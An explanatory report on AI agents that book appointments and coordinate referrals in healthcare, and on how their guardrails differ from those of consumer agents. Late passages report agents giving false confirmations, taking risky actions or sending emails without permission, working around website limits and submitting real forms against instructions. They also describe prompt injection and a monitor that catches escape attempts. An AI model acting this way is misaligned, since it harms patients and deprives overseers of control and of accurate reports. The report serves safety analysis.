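# Safety guardrails for AI agents in healthcare scheduling, referrals and care coordination, and how they differ from consumer agents

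## What scheduling, referral and care coordination agents do

AI agents are software systems that use a language model to pursue a goal over several steps, calling other programs as they go. Hospitals, clinics and insurers have begun to use them to book appointments, pass referrals from one doctor to another, and call patients after a hospital stay. A patient whose referral is never acted on goes without treatment, so mistakes can cause harm even though little of this work looks dangerous. Health systems therefore use guardrails, which are technical or organisational measures that prevent, stop or correct unsafe actions.

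### The path from one doctor to the next

When a primary care doctor in the United States finds something that needs a specialist, the doctor enters a referral in the electronic health record (EHR), the main software in which a provider keeps patients' data and orders. Someone in the practice, often a referral coordinator, sends it to the specialist's office with the notes and test results by electronic message, web portal or fax. The patient's insurer may require prior authorization, meaning it must agree the service is justified before it will pay. If so, staff gather the evidence, submit a request and wait. A scheduler at the specialist clinic then phones the patient, or the patient phones the clinic, to agree on a time, and software sends a reminder. The specialist sees the patient and writes back to the referring doctor, who acts on the findings. A similar process moves patients out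 of the hospital after a stay, with a nurse or case manager arranging follow-up visits or a place in a nursing facility.

Each handover can fail. *Mapping the literature on improving primary-to-secondary care referrals* (Björkman, Rejler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 studies and sorted the failures by stage. Doctors refer too late, or refer defensively when there is no need. Letters arrive without the patient's history or test results, so the specialist's staff have to ask again or repeat the tests. Referrals disappear between IT systems because nobody has clear responsibility for tracking them. Patients wait a long time for an appointment, or live too far away to attend. The specialist's report may never reach the referring doctor. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, so it shows where referrals go wrong but not how often.

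*Gaps in the Outpatient Referral Cascade for Patients With Medicaid* (Erfani, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 247,187 referrals that doctors at Boston's Mass General Brigham health system made in 2022 to 39 clinics at one of its hospitals. Staff scheduled 69.2% of them, and 54.1% ended in a completed visit. About 76,000 referrals never got an appointment, roughly twice the 37,000 or so that had an appointment but no completed visit, so most of the loss happens before there is an appointment to remind patients about. Patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, had 29% lower odds of completing a visit than commercially insured patients, after adjustment for age, income, language and illness. The scheduling gap also varied a great deal between clinics of the same hospital, which suggests that local procedures are part of the cause. The figures overstate the loss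 somewhat, because the researchers could not see visits that patients made elsewhere.

Physicians spend roughly fourteen hours a week on prior authorization and medication refills, according to *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for supervising coordination agents. The paper argues that staff across the field usually know what should happen next, but nobody tracks each task's state or confirms that it was actually completed, a step known as closure. A referral, for example, is not closed until the specialist has seen the patient. In Britain, where most patients need no insurer's approval, patients and family doctors also describe spending their time chasing information between services (Royal College of General Practitioners and the Patients Association, *It shouldn't be this hard*, 2026).

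### How an agent works

An agent's language model only produces text, and a surrounding program turns that text into action by running a loop. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated record system, uses a typical version. At each turn, the model receives the instruction and the full history of the interaction, may write out its reasoning, and emits one or more tool calls, which are structured requests to read from or change another system. The program carries out the calls, adds the results to the history and starts the next turn. Extra code handles tool errors, shortens overlong outputs and detects when the model is stuck repeating itself.

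Suppose an agent is told to book a referred patient with a cardiologist within two weeks. Its first tool call retrieves the referral, including the reason and urgency. The second requests free times in the cardiology calendar over the next fourteen days. The agent offers the patient two of them by phone or text, the patient picks one, and a third call creates the appointment. The loop stops when the model writes a closing message instead of another call. The loop does not check whether that message matches the calendar. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a similar scheduling design, in which the tools fetch appointment schedules, patients' preferences and clinicians' availability, and an outbound phone call can lead to an update in the EHR.

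Agents commonly reach the EHR through Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), the common standard for exchanging health record data between programs. Major EHR vendors such as Epic and Oracle Health support it. FHIR divides a record into typed units called resources. A referral is a ServiceRequest, a calendar opening is a Slot and a booking is an Appointment. Resources link to each other by identifier, so an Appointment links to the patient, the clinician and the Slot it fills. An agent reads data by searching, for instance for every Slot with the status "free" on one cardiologist's schedule. It writes data by creating or updating a resource, for instance by changing an Appointment's status from "booked" to "cancelled".

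Those links make records harder to read. To learn whether a patient has had the scan a specialist requires, an agent may have to go from the referral to the patient, then to a list of imaging reports, and then to the text of one report. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 clinical questions over FHIR data and found that both retrieving the right resources and reasoning over them limited performance. Writing to records also requires permissions. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with full access to the records still needs the right to act in them on a doctor's behalf, and that much patient data remains in separate systems.

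Marketers use the word "agent" loosely, but an agent differs from a chatbot, a fixed-rule script and decision support. A chatbot converses and produces text. In the randomized trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot took patients' histories and wrote referral reports for 111 specialists at two health centres. Among 2,069 patients, those who used it on their own needed an average of 3.14 minutes with the specialist, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. A doctor still had to read the report and act on it. A fixed-rule script can act, but only in ways a programmer set in advance, as with a phone menu or a text message sent two days before each visit. A phone menu has no option for a caller who says that Tuesday is her dialysis day and that her daughter can only drive in the mornings. Decision support advises clinicians,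 for instance with an EHR prompt that a referral looks urgent, but leaves the next step to them. An agent can interpret what the caller said, check the calendar and change the booking itself.

Whether an agent books appointments itself can depend on the product's settings. *Amazon Connect Health*, AWS's product page for its healthcare agents, states that each health system chooses whether the appointment agent books directly or passes the patient's preferences to staff.

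### What health systems use in late 2026

Amazon's product shows how quickly the scope of these agents has widened. Amazon Connect Health went on general release on 5 March 2026 with five agents, though appointment management was still a preview feature, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Connect Health, Agentic AI Built for Healthcare* (2026). On 17 November, AWS announced that the agents could now handle whole inbound calls (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). A patient can book a visit, ask for a refill and check where to park in one conversation, at any hour. AWS says the agents give no clinical advice and transfer a call to staff if it is urgent or if the caller is frustrated or asks for a human.

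AWS supports the expansion with results from UC San Diego Health, where calls that used to average four minutes became about a minute shorter, freeing roughly 630 staff hours a week, and 30% fewer callers hung up before anyone helped them. Those hours came from identity checks at the start of the call, as did the thousands of calls a week that Temple Health in Philadelphia credits to the system. Verifying a date of birth is much easier than choosing an appointment, and neither set of figures measures how well the agent chooses appointments.

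Other health systems use AI agents to manage the bookings themselves. At Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, agents in the call centre cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments, executives told Becker's Hospital Review. HonorHealth in Arizona uses agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but so far only in the departments that first tried them. Catholic Health on Long Island texts patients about referrals in more than 50 specialties. It gave a conversion rate of 20%, presumably the share of patients who went on to book, at a conference session with its supplier (summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Eliminating patient hold times*). In November the vendor Luma Health launched agents that talk patients through preparation for colonoscopies and other procedures and pass clinical questions to a nurse (Luma Health, 2026). It plans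 to add the ability to read and schedule procedure referrals this winter.

The newest example, and the closest to clinical work, is a voice agent on the nurse triage line at Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported on 3 December that the institute is extending the agent to all eight of its sites after a pilot cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Its safety depends on which calls no longer go straight to a nurse, since people in cancer treatment also call about fevers, which can be emergencies. Patients are also starting to use their own agents to book appointments. Bruce (2026), in *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, reports that Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer thinks hospitals must either block these agents or build their own.

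Some large hospital groups are cautious about using agents for clinical work. Eric Shelley, a vice president at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, told Becker's Hospital Review that agents had done well there in administrative workflows, documentation and coding, where the organisation can tolerate some errors. Shelley thought the technology was still at a very early stage for clinical workflows with almost no room for error. Mass General Brigham has not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents, and its chief information officer wants governance, security and monitoring in place first.

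In England, the most common point of contact is the phone line at the family doctor's surgery. NDTV reports that Emma, a virtual receptionist from the start-up QuantumLoopAI, answers calls for around a million patients. Healthwatch Doncaster, a local patients' body, describes a cautious design in *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026). Emma asks why the patient is ringing and sends the answer in writing to the surgery, where a member of staff reads it and decides what to do. Emma barely meets the definition of an agent above, because it takes a message and leaves the booking to people. Results still differed sharply between surgeries in South Yorkshire. The practice that had used such a system longest would do it again, but two others switched theirs off, one after patients who could not make themselves understood began queuing at the door before eight in the morning. One woman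 in serious pain was repeatedly asked by the system to repeat herself, then was told to go to the emergency department and hung up. The call appears as answered in the surgery's statistics. Healthwatch acknowledges that people mostly contact it when something has gone wrong, and it also heard from patients, many of them young, who much prefer the new system. NHS North East London's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) tells practices to carry out their own clinical safety checks before adopting a system, and to keep other routes open for people who struggle with it.

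### When a booking is a clinical decision

Northwestern sensibly separates administrative work, which tolerates errors, from clinical work, which does not. Much of scheduling is administrative, but some of its steps exist for medical reasons. In TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?*, Maggie Gentry of Community Health Network, an American provider, describes medical booking as a "gated process" controlled by the provider, the specialty and the referral. At the network's urgent care centres, patients booking online must answer a triage question by ticking a box to confirm that their symptoms are not an emergency. Many miss the box and get stuck, and an agent now shows them how to go back and tick it.

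The overlap between scheduling and clinical decisions is clearer in cancer care. When a newly diagnosed patient calls Duke, a coordinator spends 10 to 15 minutes reading the chart and applying a set of rules to decide which doctor the patient should see and how soon. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation built a tool that uses a language model to do this reading in about 14 seconds. It went live for breast cancer patients on 3 March 2026. In a test on 30 past cases, the tool matched the answers of Duke's clinical leads in 29. The one miss came from ambiguous wording about how recent the patient's imaging was, a clinical detail that determined the correct booking. With only 30 cases, the tool's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to nearly 100%.

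Chu and colleagues advise doctors to start agents on tasks that are reversible and carry little clinical risk. Booking an appointment does not always qualify, even though anyone can cancel it. If a patient with a fast-growing tumour gets a slot six weeks out, or a slot with the wrong kind of surgeon, cancelling it later does not recover the lost time. At Duke, the coordinator still reviews the tool's answer before booking. Amazon's appointment agent can book complex specialty visits directly, following the health system's own triage rules, so the written rules have to cover whatever the coordinator would have noticed in the chart.

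## How an agent's error reaches the patient

The details a coordinator notices in the chart matter most when a referral may turn out to be cancer. Suppose a family doctor sees a 58-year-old woman with rectal bleeding, a recent change in bowel habit and mild anaemia. The doctor suspects bowel cancer, marks the referral urgent and asks for a specialist visit within two weeks. A health system agent, meaning one that a hospital, clinic or insurer deploys, then has to read the referral, classify it, book the visit, tell the patient and close the case.

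### One referral, step by step

The agent can miss how urgent a case is when it first reads the referral. Referrals combine coded fields with free text. If someone left the priority field on "routine" but the doctor's letter ends by asking for an appointment within two weeks, an agent that relies on the field puts the patient in the ordinary queue, where she may wait for months. The free text is often hard to use too. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) studied the service family doctors use to ask hospital specialists for advice before, or instead of, making a referral. HSSIB's *Electronic patient record systems* (2026) describes requests that ranged from one short question to an attachment with the patient's full clinical record. Specialists sometimes struggled to work out what the doctor was asking.

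Sometimes the referral contains no obvious warning. Sean Kelly, chief medical officer of the software company Imprivata, imagines a doctor who orders an ultrasound for new leg swelling and an agent that books it for the following week. The swelling comes from a blood clot, which reaches the patient's lungs before the scan. The agent completed its task by any operational measure. Kelly argues that the urgency depended on symptoms, history and changes over time, which structured data may not show.

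If the agent does recognise the urgency, it still has to choose the right clinic. It could send the woman to a blood specialist because of her anaemia, or to a haemorrhoid clinic because of her bleeding. Either clinic would accept the booking, so the mistake would go unnoticed until a doctor there realised she needed a colonoscopy. HSSIB found that hospitals sometimes asked the family doctor for a new referral when they redirected a patient to another specialty. The woman would then have to wait again for the second clinic.

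Rules about missing information can also delay her care. Clinics often want a stool test for traces of blood before they investigate the bowel. *Colorectal cancer prevalence in faecal immunochemical test non-returners* (2024) followed 7,345 Scottish patients with suspicious symptoms, of whom 874 never returned the test. The hospital investigated patients whether or not they had returned it. Among those who had bowel investigations, doctors found cancer in 3.6% of patients who had returned the test and 5.4% of those who had not. An agent told to hold each urgent booking until the result arrives would delay about one cancer diagnosis for every 19 such patients. The non-returners were also more likely to have rectal bleeding, like the woman in the example.

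The usual problem at the booking step is a stale record. The result of a tool call stays in the model's history even if someone changes the EHR a minute later. The agent may offer the woman a Thursday slot that another patient took while she was checking her diary, or send the details to a phone number she gave up two years ago. If the booking request then fails and the agent tells her that she is all set for Thursday, it has given a false confirmation, which means it says or records that something was done when nothing changed in the system concerned. This is worse for her than being told the booking failed, because she stops looking for an appointment.

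Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), who build voice agents for patient calls at Hippocratic AI, measured the company's rate of false confirmations in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*. The rate was 0.49% across thousands of audited scheduling interactions, and it fell to 0.13% when the company added a check during the call. At the higher rate, a health system with 10,000 such calls a month would leave 49 patients expecting a visit that does not exist. Wu and colleagues suggest the problem could get worse if a developer optimises an agent for something easy to count, such as calls that end in a confirmed booking, because the agent can learn to produce text that reads like a completed step.

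Even a real appointment does not help the woman if the message about it never reaches her or she cannot understand it. HSSIB's *Clinical investigation booking systems failures* (2023) describes a three-year-old from a Romanian family who needed an urgent scan under anaesthetic. The hospital's letter was in English. The parents recognised the date, time and place but not the instruction to stop feeding the child beforehand, so staff had to cancel the scan. Two weeks later a secretary noticed that nobody had rebooked it and raised this, but got no answer. Eleven weeks passed before the booking team received the confirmation it was waiting for. The hospital then sent another letter in English, and the child arrived having eaten again. The scan took place a day late and showed cancer. The child later died, although nothing suggested that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. Colonoscopy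 also depends on preparation at home, so the woman may still be unable to have the procedure after an agent records "instructions sent".

The last failure comes when the agent closes the referral too early. Many systems make it natural to mark a referral complete once it has an appointment, but patients miss appointments, including urgent ones for suspected bowel cancer. Scanella, Singh and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody clearly understood why (*Non-Attendance in Two-week wait and Urgent Colorectal Cancer Referrals*). If the woman stays at home on the day and the agent has already closed her case, her name will not be on any list. *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance* (2022) used a stricter rule and counted a recommended clinic visit as closed only when the patient attended. The researchers pointed out that even this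 leaves the medical question open, since a patient can attend and still have no diagnosis.

### Errors that start in the conversation

An agent that talks to patients, rather than working only from written records, can also miss what they mention in passing, mishear them, forget what they said or push a hesitant person into saying yes.

A red-flag symptom is one that needs urgent care, whatever the patient called about. Suppose the woman phones to move her appointment back a week and adds that she has been feeling faint and the bleeding is heavier. An agent that only handles bookings will find her a later slot, though she needs to be seen today. Mukherjee and colleagues report that patients mention a symptom in 2.74% of Hippocratic AI's scheduling calls. Most of those symptoms are presumably not emergencies, but the agent has to recognise the ones that are. In one call the company describes,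 a patient asking for an appointment turned out to have had several recent falls, a blow to the head and severe weakness, and the agent transferred her to a member of staff.

*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that deal with patients, gives no credit for triage questions that an agent asks after booking the appointment, because by then the answers cannot affect the decision about care.

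Many mistakes that look like poor reasoning begin as transcription errors. A typical voice agent converts speech to text before passing it to a language model, so the model may reason correctly about words the patient never said. Short replies are especially risky because they give the software little context for correcting errors. Mukherjee and colleagues list "no" heard as "now" and "five" heard as "fine". If the agent asks whether the bleeding has stopped, one wrong word can reverse the answer. On real calls, a commercial speech recogniser got 2.4% of single-word replies wrong. Hippocratic AI cut this to 0.2% by having a second model use the rest of the conversation to choose among similar-sounding words.

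Voice agents also mishear names and numbers in other industries. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that recognition errors in telecom and retail calls fell mainly on names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar items, and that some agents failed to recover even when callers spelled out their names. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), among voice agents that transcribe speech first, those that got at least 70% of key names and codes right completed 60% of their tasks, compared with 37% for the rest. The same researchers note that a caller who hears a wrong confirmation code cannot tell from the context that it is wrong. The woman in the example could likewise write down the wrong date without realizing it.

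Word error rate, the standard measure of speech recognition, is the share of words that the software gets wrong, so it counts "no" the same as "um". In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to judge how much each transcription error in doctor-patient conversations would matter clinically. Word error rate and a range of other common measures correlated poorly with their judgements. An agent with a low word error rate may therefore still mishear the words that decide a patient's care.

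Patients also call from noisy places. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested voice agents on simulated customer-service calls. Even with clean audio, they completed only 38.7% of calls. With a television on, they completed 8.6%, partly because they mistook the broadcast for the caller and answered it. Some of the connections had noise reduction switched off, so a careful installation might do better. In *τ-Voice* (March 2026), voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and 26–38% with noise, accents and interruptions, while a text-based model completed 85%. Neither test used medical calls, and the agents in both lacked the specialised speech software that a healthcare vendor can add.

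Speech recognition works less well in some languages, so some groups of patients bear more of the errors. Mukherjee and colleagues describe software that transcribed the Spanish "sí" (yes) as the letter C. General-purpose Arabic systems often get more than 30% of words wrong in medication names, partly because Arabic dialects differ so much. Systems make further mistakes when callers switch languages mid-sentence, for instance to give a number in English. If the woman speaks Arabic and takes a blood thinner, the agent may fail to record the drug the colonoscopy team most needs to know about.

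In long conversations, an agent can also lose information it first recorded correctly. Hippocratic AI's calls after hospital discharge often run past 60 turns. As a call grows, the model becomes more likely to drift or leave things out, and it can attach an answer to the wrong question or overwrite a correct one. A patient who mentions her blood thinner in the second minute might still be given the standard preparation instructions in the twentieth. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, agents sometimes failed to carry out an action the caller had confirmed because the caller had moved on to the next request. If a patient accepts a Thursday slot and immediately asks about parking, for example, the agent might answer the question without booking the appointment. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) is about safety-critical information, such as when to seek further help, that goes unsaid because the patient interrupted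 the agent.

### How small errors add up

An agent can be very accurate at each step and still fail often. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is p^n. Suppose the bowel referral takes 27 steps, counting every record lookup, question and update, and each succeeds 99% of the time. The chance that all 27 succeed is 0.99^27, or about 76%, so nearly one referral in four has an error. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to 97%.

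*τ-Elicitation* (2026) tested how well voice agents collect details from callers. Success fell as the number of details rose, roughly as if each detail had an independent 77% chance of being right, which would give 77% for one, 59% for two and 46% for three. Transcription caused 42 of the 81 agent failures, more than any other factor. Agents got phone numbers right in all three attempts 46.7% of the time, but medication names only 1.7% of the time. The agents had no list of possible drugs, which a health system could provide.

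The steps of a real referral are rarely independent. A bad phone line makes every question harder, so errors tend to fall in the same calls. If a referral takes 27 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the share of calls with no errors could be as low as 73%, if no call had more than one error, or as high as 99%, if all the errors fell in the same 1% of calls. Clustering leaves more calls free of errors, but the errors may well affect the same people each time, such as those with strong accents or poor reception.

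An early error can also undermine later steps that the agent carries out correctly. If the agent reads the woman's referral as routine, it can then choose the right clinic for a routine case, book a real slot, send a clear message and log everything correctly. She still waits for months, even though 26 of the 27 steps succeeded. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, notes that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions. But many errors, such as a misspelt street name, are harmless, so the 24% in the calculation is not a rate of harm.

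Catching and fixing errors between steps can greatly raise the overall success rate. If the system catches and fixes a share r of errors before the next step, each step's success rate rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. When r is 50%, a 99% step becomes a 99.5% step, and a sequence of 27 such steps succeeds 87% of the time. When r is 90%, the sequence succeeds 97% of the time. In *τ-Elicitation*, checking each answer and trying again raised success on tasks with several details from 64% to 82%, which removed half of the failures.

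*Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026), which reviews existing tests of noisy calls, warns that an agent can ask for clarification and still fail to get the task back on track. A check for errors also needs information that the error has not affected. If the software heard "fine" when the patient said "five", comparing the booking with the transcript will not reveal the error, because the transcript contains the same mistake.

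### Why nobody notices

Hospital software can raise an alarm in response to an event, such as an abnormal blood result, but if nobody books an appointment, there is no event to trigger the alarm.

The clearest evidence comes from a record system with no AI in it. In October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced a new EHR at its Mann-Grandstaff medical centre. Doctors chose a destination for each order from a menu. If they picked one the system could not deliver to, it sent the order to an "unknown queue" that staff did not know existed. The doctor could sign the order as usual, and it appeared to have gone through. The old system would have rejected it with an alert. The VA inspector general's report *New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022) counted more than 11,000 such orders by June 2021.

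Clinical reviewers later identified 149 cases of harm and rated two major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one major case, a homeless patient at risk of suicide never got the psychiatric follow-up that a clinician had ordered. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and was hospitalized. The reviewers rated the harm as minor for a patient with uncontrolled diabetes who waited 14 months for an appointment. The inspectors rejected the department leaders' arguments that radiology orders, about 77% of the total, did not belong in the count and that human error was the main reason orders went unfilled.

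A missed visit can go unscheduled in the same way. EHRIntelligence's *VA EHR system issues have led to patient harm, one patient death* reports that the new EHR failed to add a patient's missed appointment in Ohio to the rescheduling queue. The patient died of an accidental overdose about seven weeks later, and inspectors concluded that the error had contributed to the death. VA OIG (2024) also lists a system error that kept staff from completing the minimum required scheduling attempts.

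Patients and referring doctors are badly placed to notice a lost referral. Patients expect to wait, so a lost referral feels to them like a slow one. Referring doctors expect to hear from the specialist, but *Improving the Effectiveness of Electronic Health Record-Based Referral Processes*, a 2012 review, cites studies in which specialists sent no feedback in 15–45% of referrals, and recommends automatic status updates for this reason. When silence is that common, doctors can infer little from it. HSSIB found English family doctors sending themselves reminders to chase patients, and services keeping spreadsheets outside the official system. These habits are undocumented guardrails, and a hospital that gives the coordinator's job to an agent could remove them without knowing they existed.

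### How often people lose referrals without AI

An agent does not have to be perfect to improve on current practice. Barely half of the Boston referrals that Erfani and colleagues studied ended in a completed visit. In England, the patients' body Healthwatch commissioned a poll of 2,622 adults whose family doctor had referred them in the previous year. *One in seven patients stuck in a GP referrals 'black hole'* (2025) reports that 14% had a referral that was delayed, lost, rejected or never sent. Of those, 71% found out that they were not on a waiting list only by chasing the health service themselves. The full report, *Closing referral black holes*, found that 75% of people with a referral problem reported at least one bad effect on their health or wellbeing, compared with 36% of people without one. At the institution in the radiology study, one in seven of the follow-up actions recommended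 after scans did not happen.

Harm is much harder to count. HSSIB describes a patient whose family doctor had asked urologists about blood in her urine. The hospital accidentally cancelled the resulting referral and told neither the doctor nor the patient. When she sought help again six months later, she had endometrial cancer that needed major surgery. Another patient, who had epilepsy, died after a seizure while an urgent referral had gone unanswered for more than six weeks, and the coroner named that delay as one of several factors. Doctors in England made more than 8.5 million requests for specialist advice over the three years HSSIB examined, with few formal reports of harm. But family doctors often do not file such reports, so HSSIB could not estimate the risk. An earlier HSSIB investigation looked at hospital appointments that staff intended to make but never booked. It concluded that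 such incidents appear common but gave no rate.

Hippocratic AI's 0.49% can't be compared with Healthwatch's 14% to judge whether the agent is safer, because the first figure covers one type of error in one conversation, while the second covers everything that can go wrong between the family doctor and the waiting list, including referrals that a specialist rejected on purpose. A fair comparison would follow similar referrals, with and without an agent, until the patient is seen. It would also have to consider how errors spread, since an agent with a bad rule misreads every letter the rule applies to, while a tired coordinator may misread only one. A faulty menu at one medical centre misdirected thousands of orders in much the same way.

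### A framework for sorting the risks

Hospitals need a way to review all these failures before they deploy an agent. Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues (2026) offer one in *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI*. They convened a taskforce on voice AI with members from industry, universities and clinical informatics, worked through five use cases, and agreed on risks at four levels and measures to reduce them. The table applies their list to the bowel cancer referral.

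| Level | What the framework calls for | A failure it addresses in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Checks on transcription, answers based on approved knowledge, conversation checklists, tests for demographic bias, and triggers for escalation (handing the case to a human who can judge it) that testers have tried to defeat | The agent mishears the woman's answer about bleeding and never asks again |
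| Data | Secure identity checks, high-quality data, common standards and strict governance | The agent opens the wrong patient's record or texts an old phone number |
| Patient | Equal access, a judgement of whether an AI call suits this patient, and a clear route to a human | The woman speaks little English and cannot get past the agent |
| Clinician | Priorities among alerts, clear liability, results that appear in the normal workflow, and the right to override the agent | A warning about heavier bleeding sits unread among hundreds of routine notes |

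The framework is based on expert agreement, so a hospital can use it to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how often each failure happens or how well each measure works. Real failures can also involve more than one of its levels. The Romanian parents had a problem at the patient level, but part of the cause was in the data. The NHS's national patient database has a field for a person's preferred form of written communication, and HSSIB found that staff often leave it empty.

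Jayaraman and colleagues also single out the balance between precision and recall in recognising symptoms. Recall is the share of real warning signs that the agent catches, and precision is the share of what it flags that is a real warning sign. An agent that sends every mention of stomach ache to a nurse will catch the woman's bleeding, but it will also lengthen her wait for the nurse's call.

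## How health system agents differ from consumer agents

A consumer agent is one that a person uses for their own errands, such as booking dinner. That person chooses the agent and can watch it work, whereas a patient with rectal bleeding can do neither with the agent that handles her referral. Both agents may run on the same language model and make similar tool calls, but their mistakes affect different people and are discovered in different ways.

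### Two wrong bookings

Oliver Kharraz, founder of the American appointment-booking company Zocdoc, said in April that booking a doctor's appointment "should be as easy as booking dinner", as the company announced a partnership with the review site Yelp (Zocdoc, 2026). In a 2022 survey cited by TechTarget, about 70% of patients said they had tried to book online but ended up phoning the doctor's office.

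But the two tasks differ when something goes wrong. The man's agent might book his table for four on Saturday instead of Friday. A hospital's agent might book the woman, who has an urgent referral for suspected bowel cancer, into a haemorrhoid clinic in six weeks' time.

| | Wrong restaurant booking | Wrong clinic booking |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the instruction | The man | The hospital, through its scheduling rules |
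| Who bears the error | The man and his guests | The woman |
| Who can see it | The man, as soon as he reads the confirmation | Someone who knows both her referral and what each clinic does |
| Whether that person can undo it | Yes, usually in a minute | She can cancel, but she cannot recover lost weeks |
| When it shows | On Friday evening at the latest | Perhaps not until a doctor sees her |
| Whose place it uses up | Another diner's | Another patient's |
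| Whose data the agent may read | The man's own | That of any patient whose record the hospital lets it open |
| Who must answer for it | Mostly the man, who chose the agent | The hospital, which chose the agent for her |

The differences in the first two rows affect how quickly an agent improves. The man will stop using his agent if it keeps getting dates wrong, but a patient cannot choose to stop using a clinic's agent. ReferralMD (2026), which sells referral software, launched a voice agent in August that phones patients and books them according to each customer's rules on visit reason, specialty, location and insurance. The patient can turn down a time but cannot see the rules used to choose it. The clinic that pays for the agent sees shorter phone queues, and it may never learn which bookings were wrong.

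A wrong clinic booking is slow to fix because appointments are scarce. Patients in American cities wait an average of 23.5 days for a non-urgent physical with a family doctor, according to a 2025 survey that Kayser cites. A patient who cancels a wrong appointment may have to join the queue again, while someone with a wrong restaurant booking can eat somewhere else.

Because appointments are scarce, a health system agent also has to divide them among patients whose interests conflict, whereas a consumer agent has one client. For example, TechTarget's *Athenahealth expands AI-driven patient engagement capabilities* describes how the software company athenahealth has built a tool that finds slots left open by cancellations and texts patients to fill them. If such a slot goes to whoever replies first, it may go to the patient with the most free time and the best phone signal instead of the one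 who is most ill. This can happen without any booking error, and no individual patient could spot it.

Giving a hospital's agent access to data involves a trade-off that does not arise with the restaurant agent. The more records the hospital's agent can open, the more damage it does by opening the wrong one. But the woman's chart contains the blood test and the doctor's letter that would show the haemorrhoid clinic to be a mistake. Limiting the agent to the calendar protects her privacy but removes its best chance of noticing the error.

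### Safeguards that need someone watching

Developers of consumer agents rely heavily on the user to prevent harm. At its release in July 2025, for instance, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked for permission before steps with real consequences, such as a purchase. It refused some high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers, and required the user to supervise others, such as sending email. Zocdoc now similarly requires other companies' agents to get the patient's consent before they book or cancel an appointment, according to *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026).

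Asking for confirmation works if the person can recognise a wrong answer. The man can catch a mistake when the agent asks "Saturday at seven?" because he knows which evening he wanted. The woman does not know which clinic investigates her symptoms. If the agent asks her to confirm a visit to the haemorrhoid clinic, she will probably say yes, since haemorrhoids do cause bleeding. The hospital then has a record that she agreed to a booking that neither she nor the agent understood.

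Refusal as a guardrail depends on the user seeing it and finding another way to do the task. If a consumer agent will not transfer money, the user can open a banking app. If a hospital's agent declines to process a referral at two in the morning, the referral waits until a member of staff finds it, and the patient does not know it has stalled. Rules against dangerous bookings are also harder to write than rules against bank transfers, because a dangerous booking can look exactly like a safe one.

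Hospitals buy these agents to save on staff work. ReferralMD, for example, advertises bookings "without manual intervention". Under close supervision, a hospital would save little because it would have to pay someone to watch every call.

These safeguards can fail even when the user is paying attention, because they depend on the model stopping to ask. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 4.6 model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission when it operated a computer, and in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to finish a task (NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*). Outsiders can also interfere by putting text on a web page that tells the agent to ignore its instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Training cannot fully prevent such attacks, so developers also limit what the agent can reach, according to the website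 AI Productivity's description of how Anthropic contains its agents.

Some safeguards work without a user. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors models in the company's test environments for attempts to escape or to probe the environment aggressively. It blocks any such action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Hospitals could use the same sequence but would need a different detector, because a booking at the wrong clinic does not look like an attack. AWS told Kayser that it has learned from its sister company One Medical, a primary care provider, to use fixed rules for situations that need a human. Amazon also uses AI systems to monitor its own health assistant's conversations for unsafe replies, and clinicians continually review them.

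### How agents behave when a website stops them

Websites have their own safeguards, such as required fields, login pages and download restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, shows that agents do not always respect them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

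In one test, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to open or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form on the government website. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that this happened several times in the same evaluation. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes another test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

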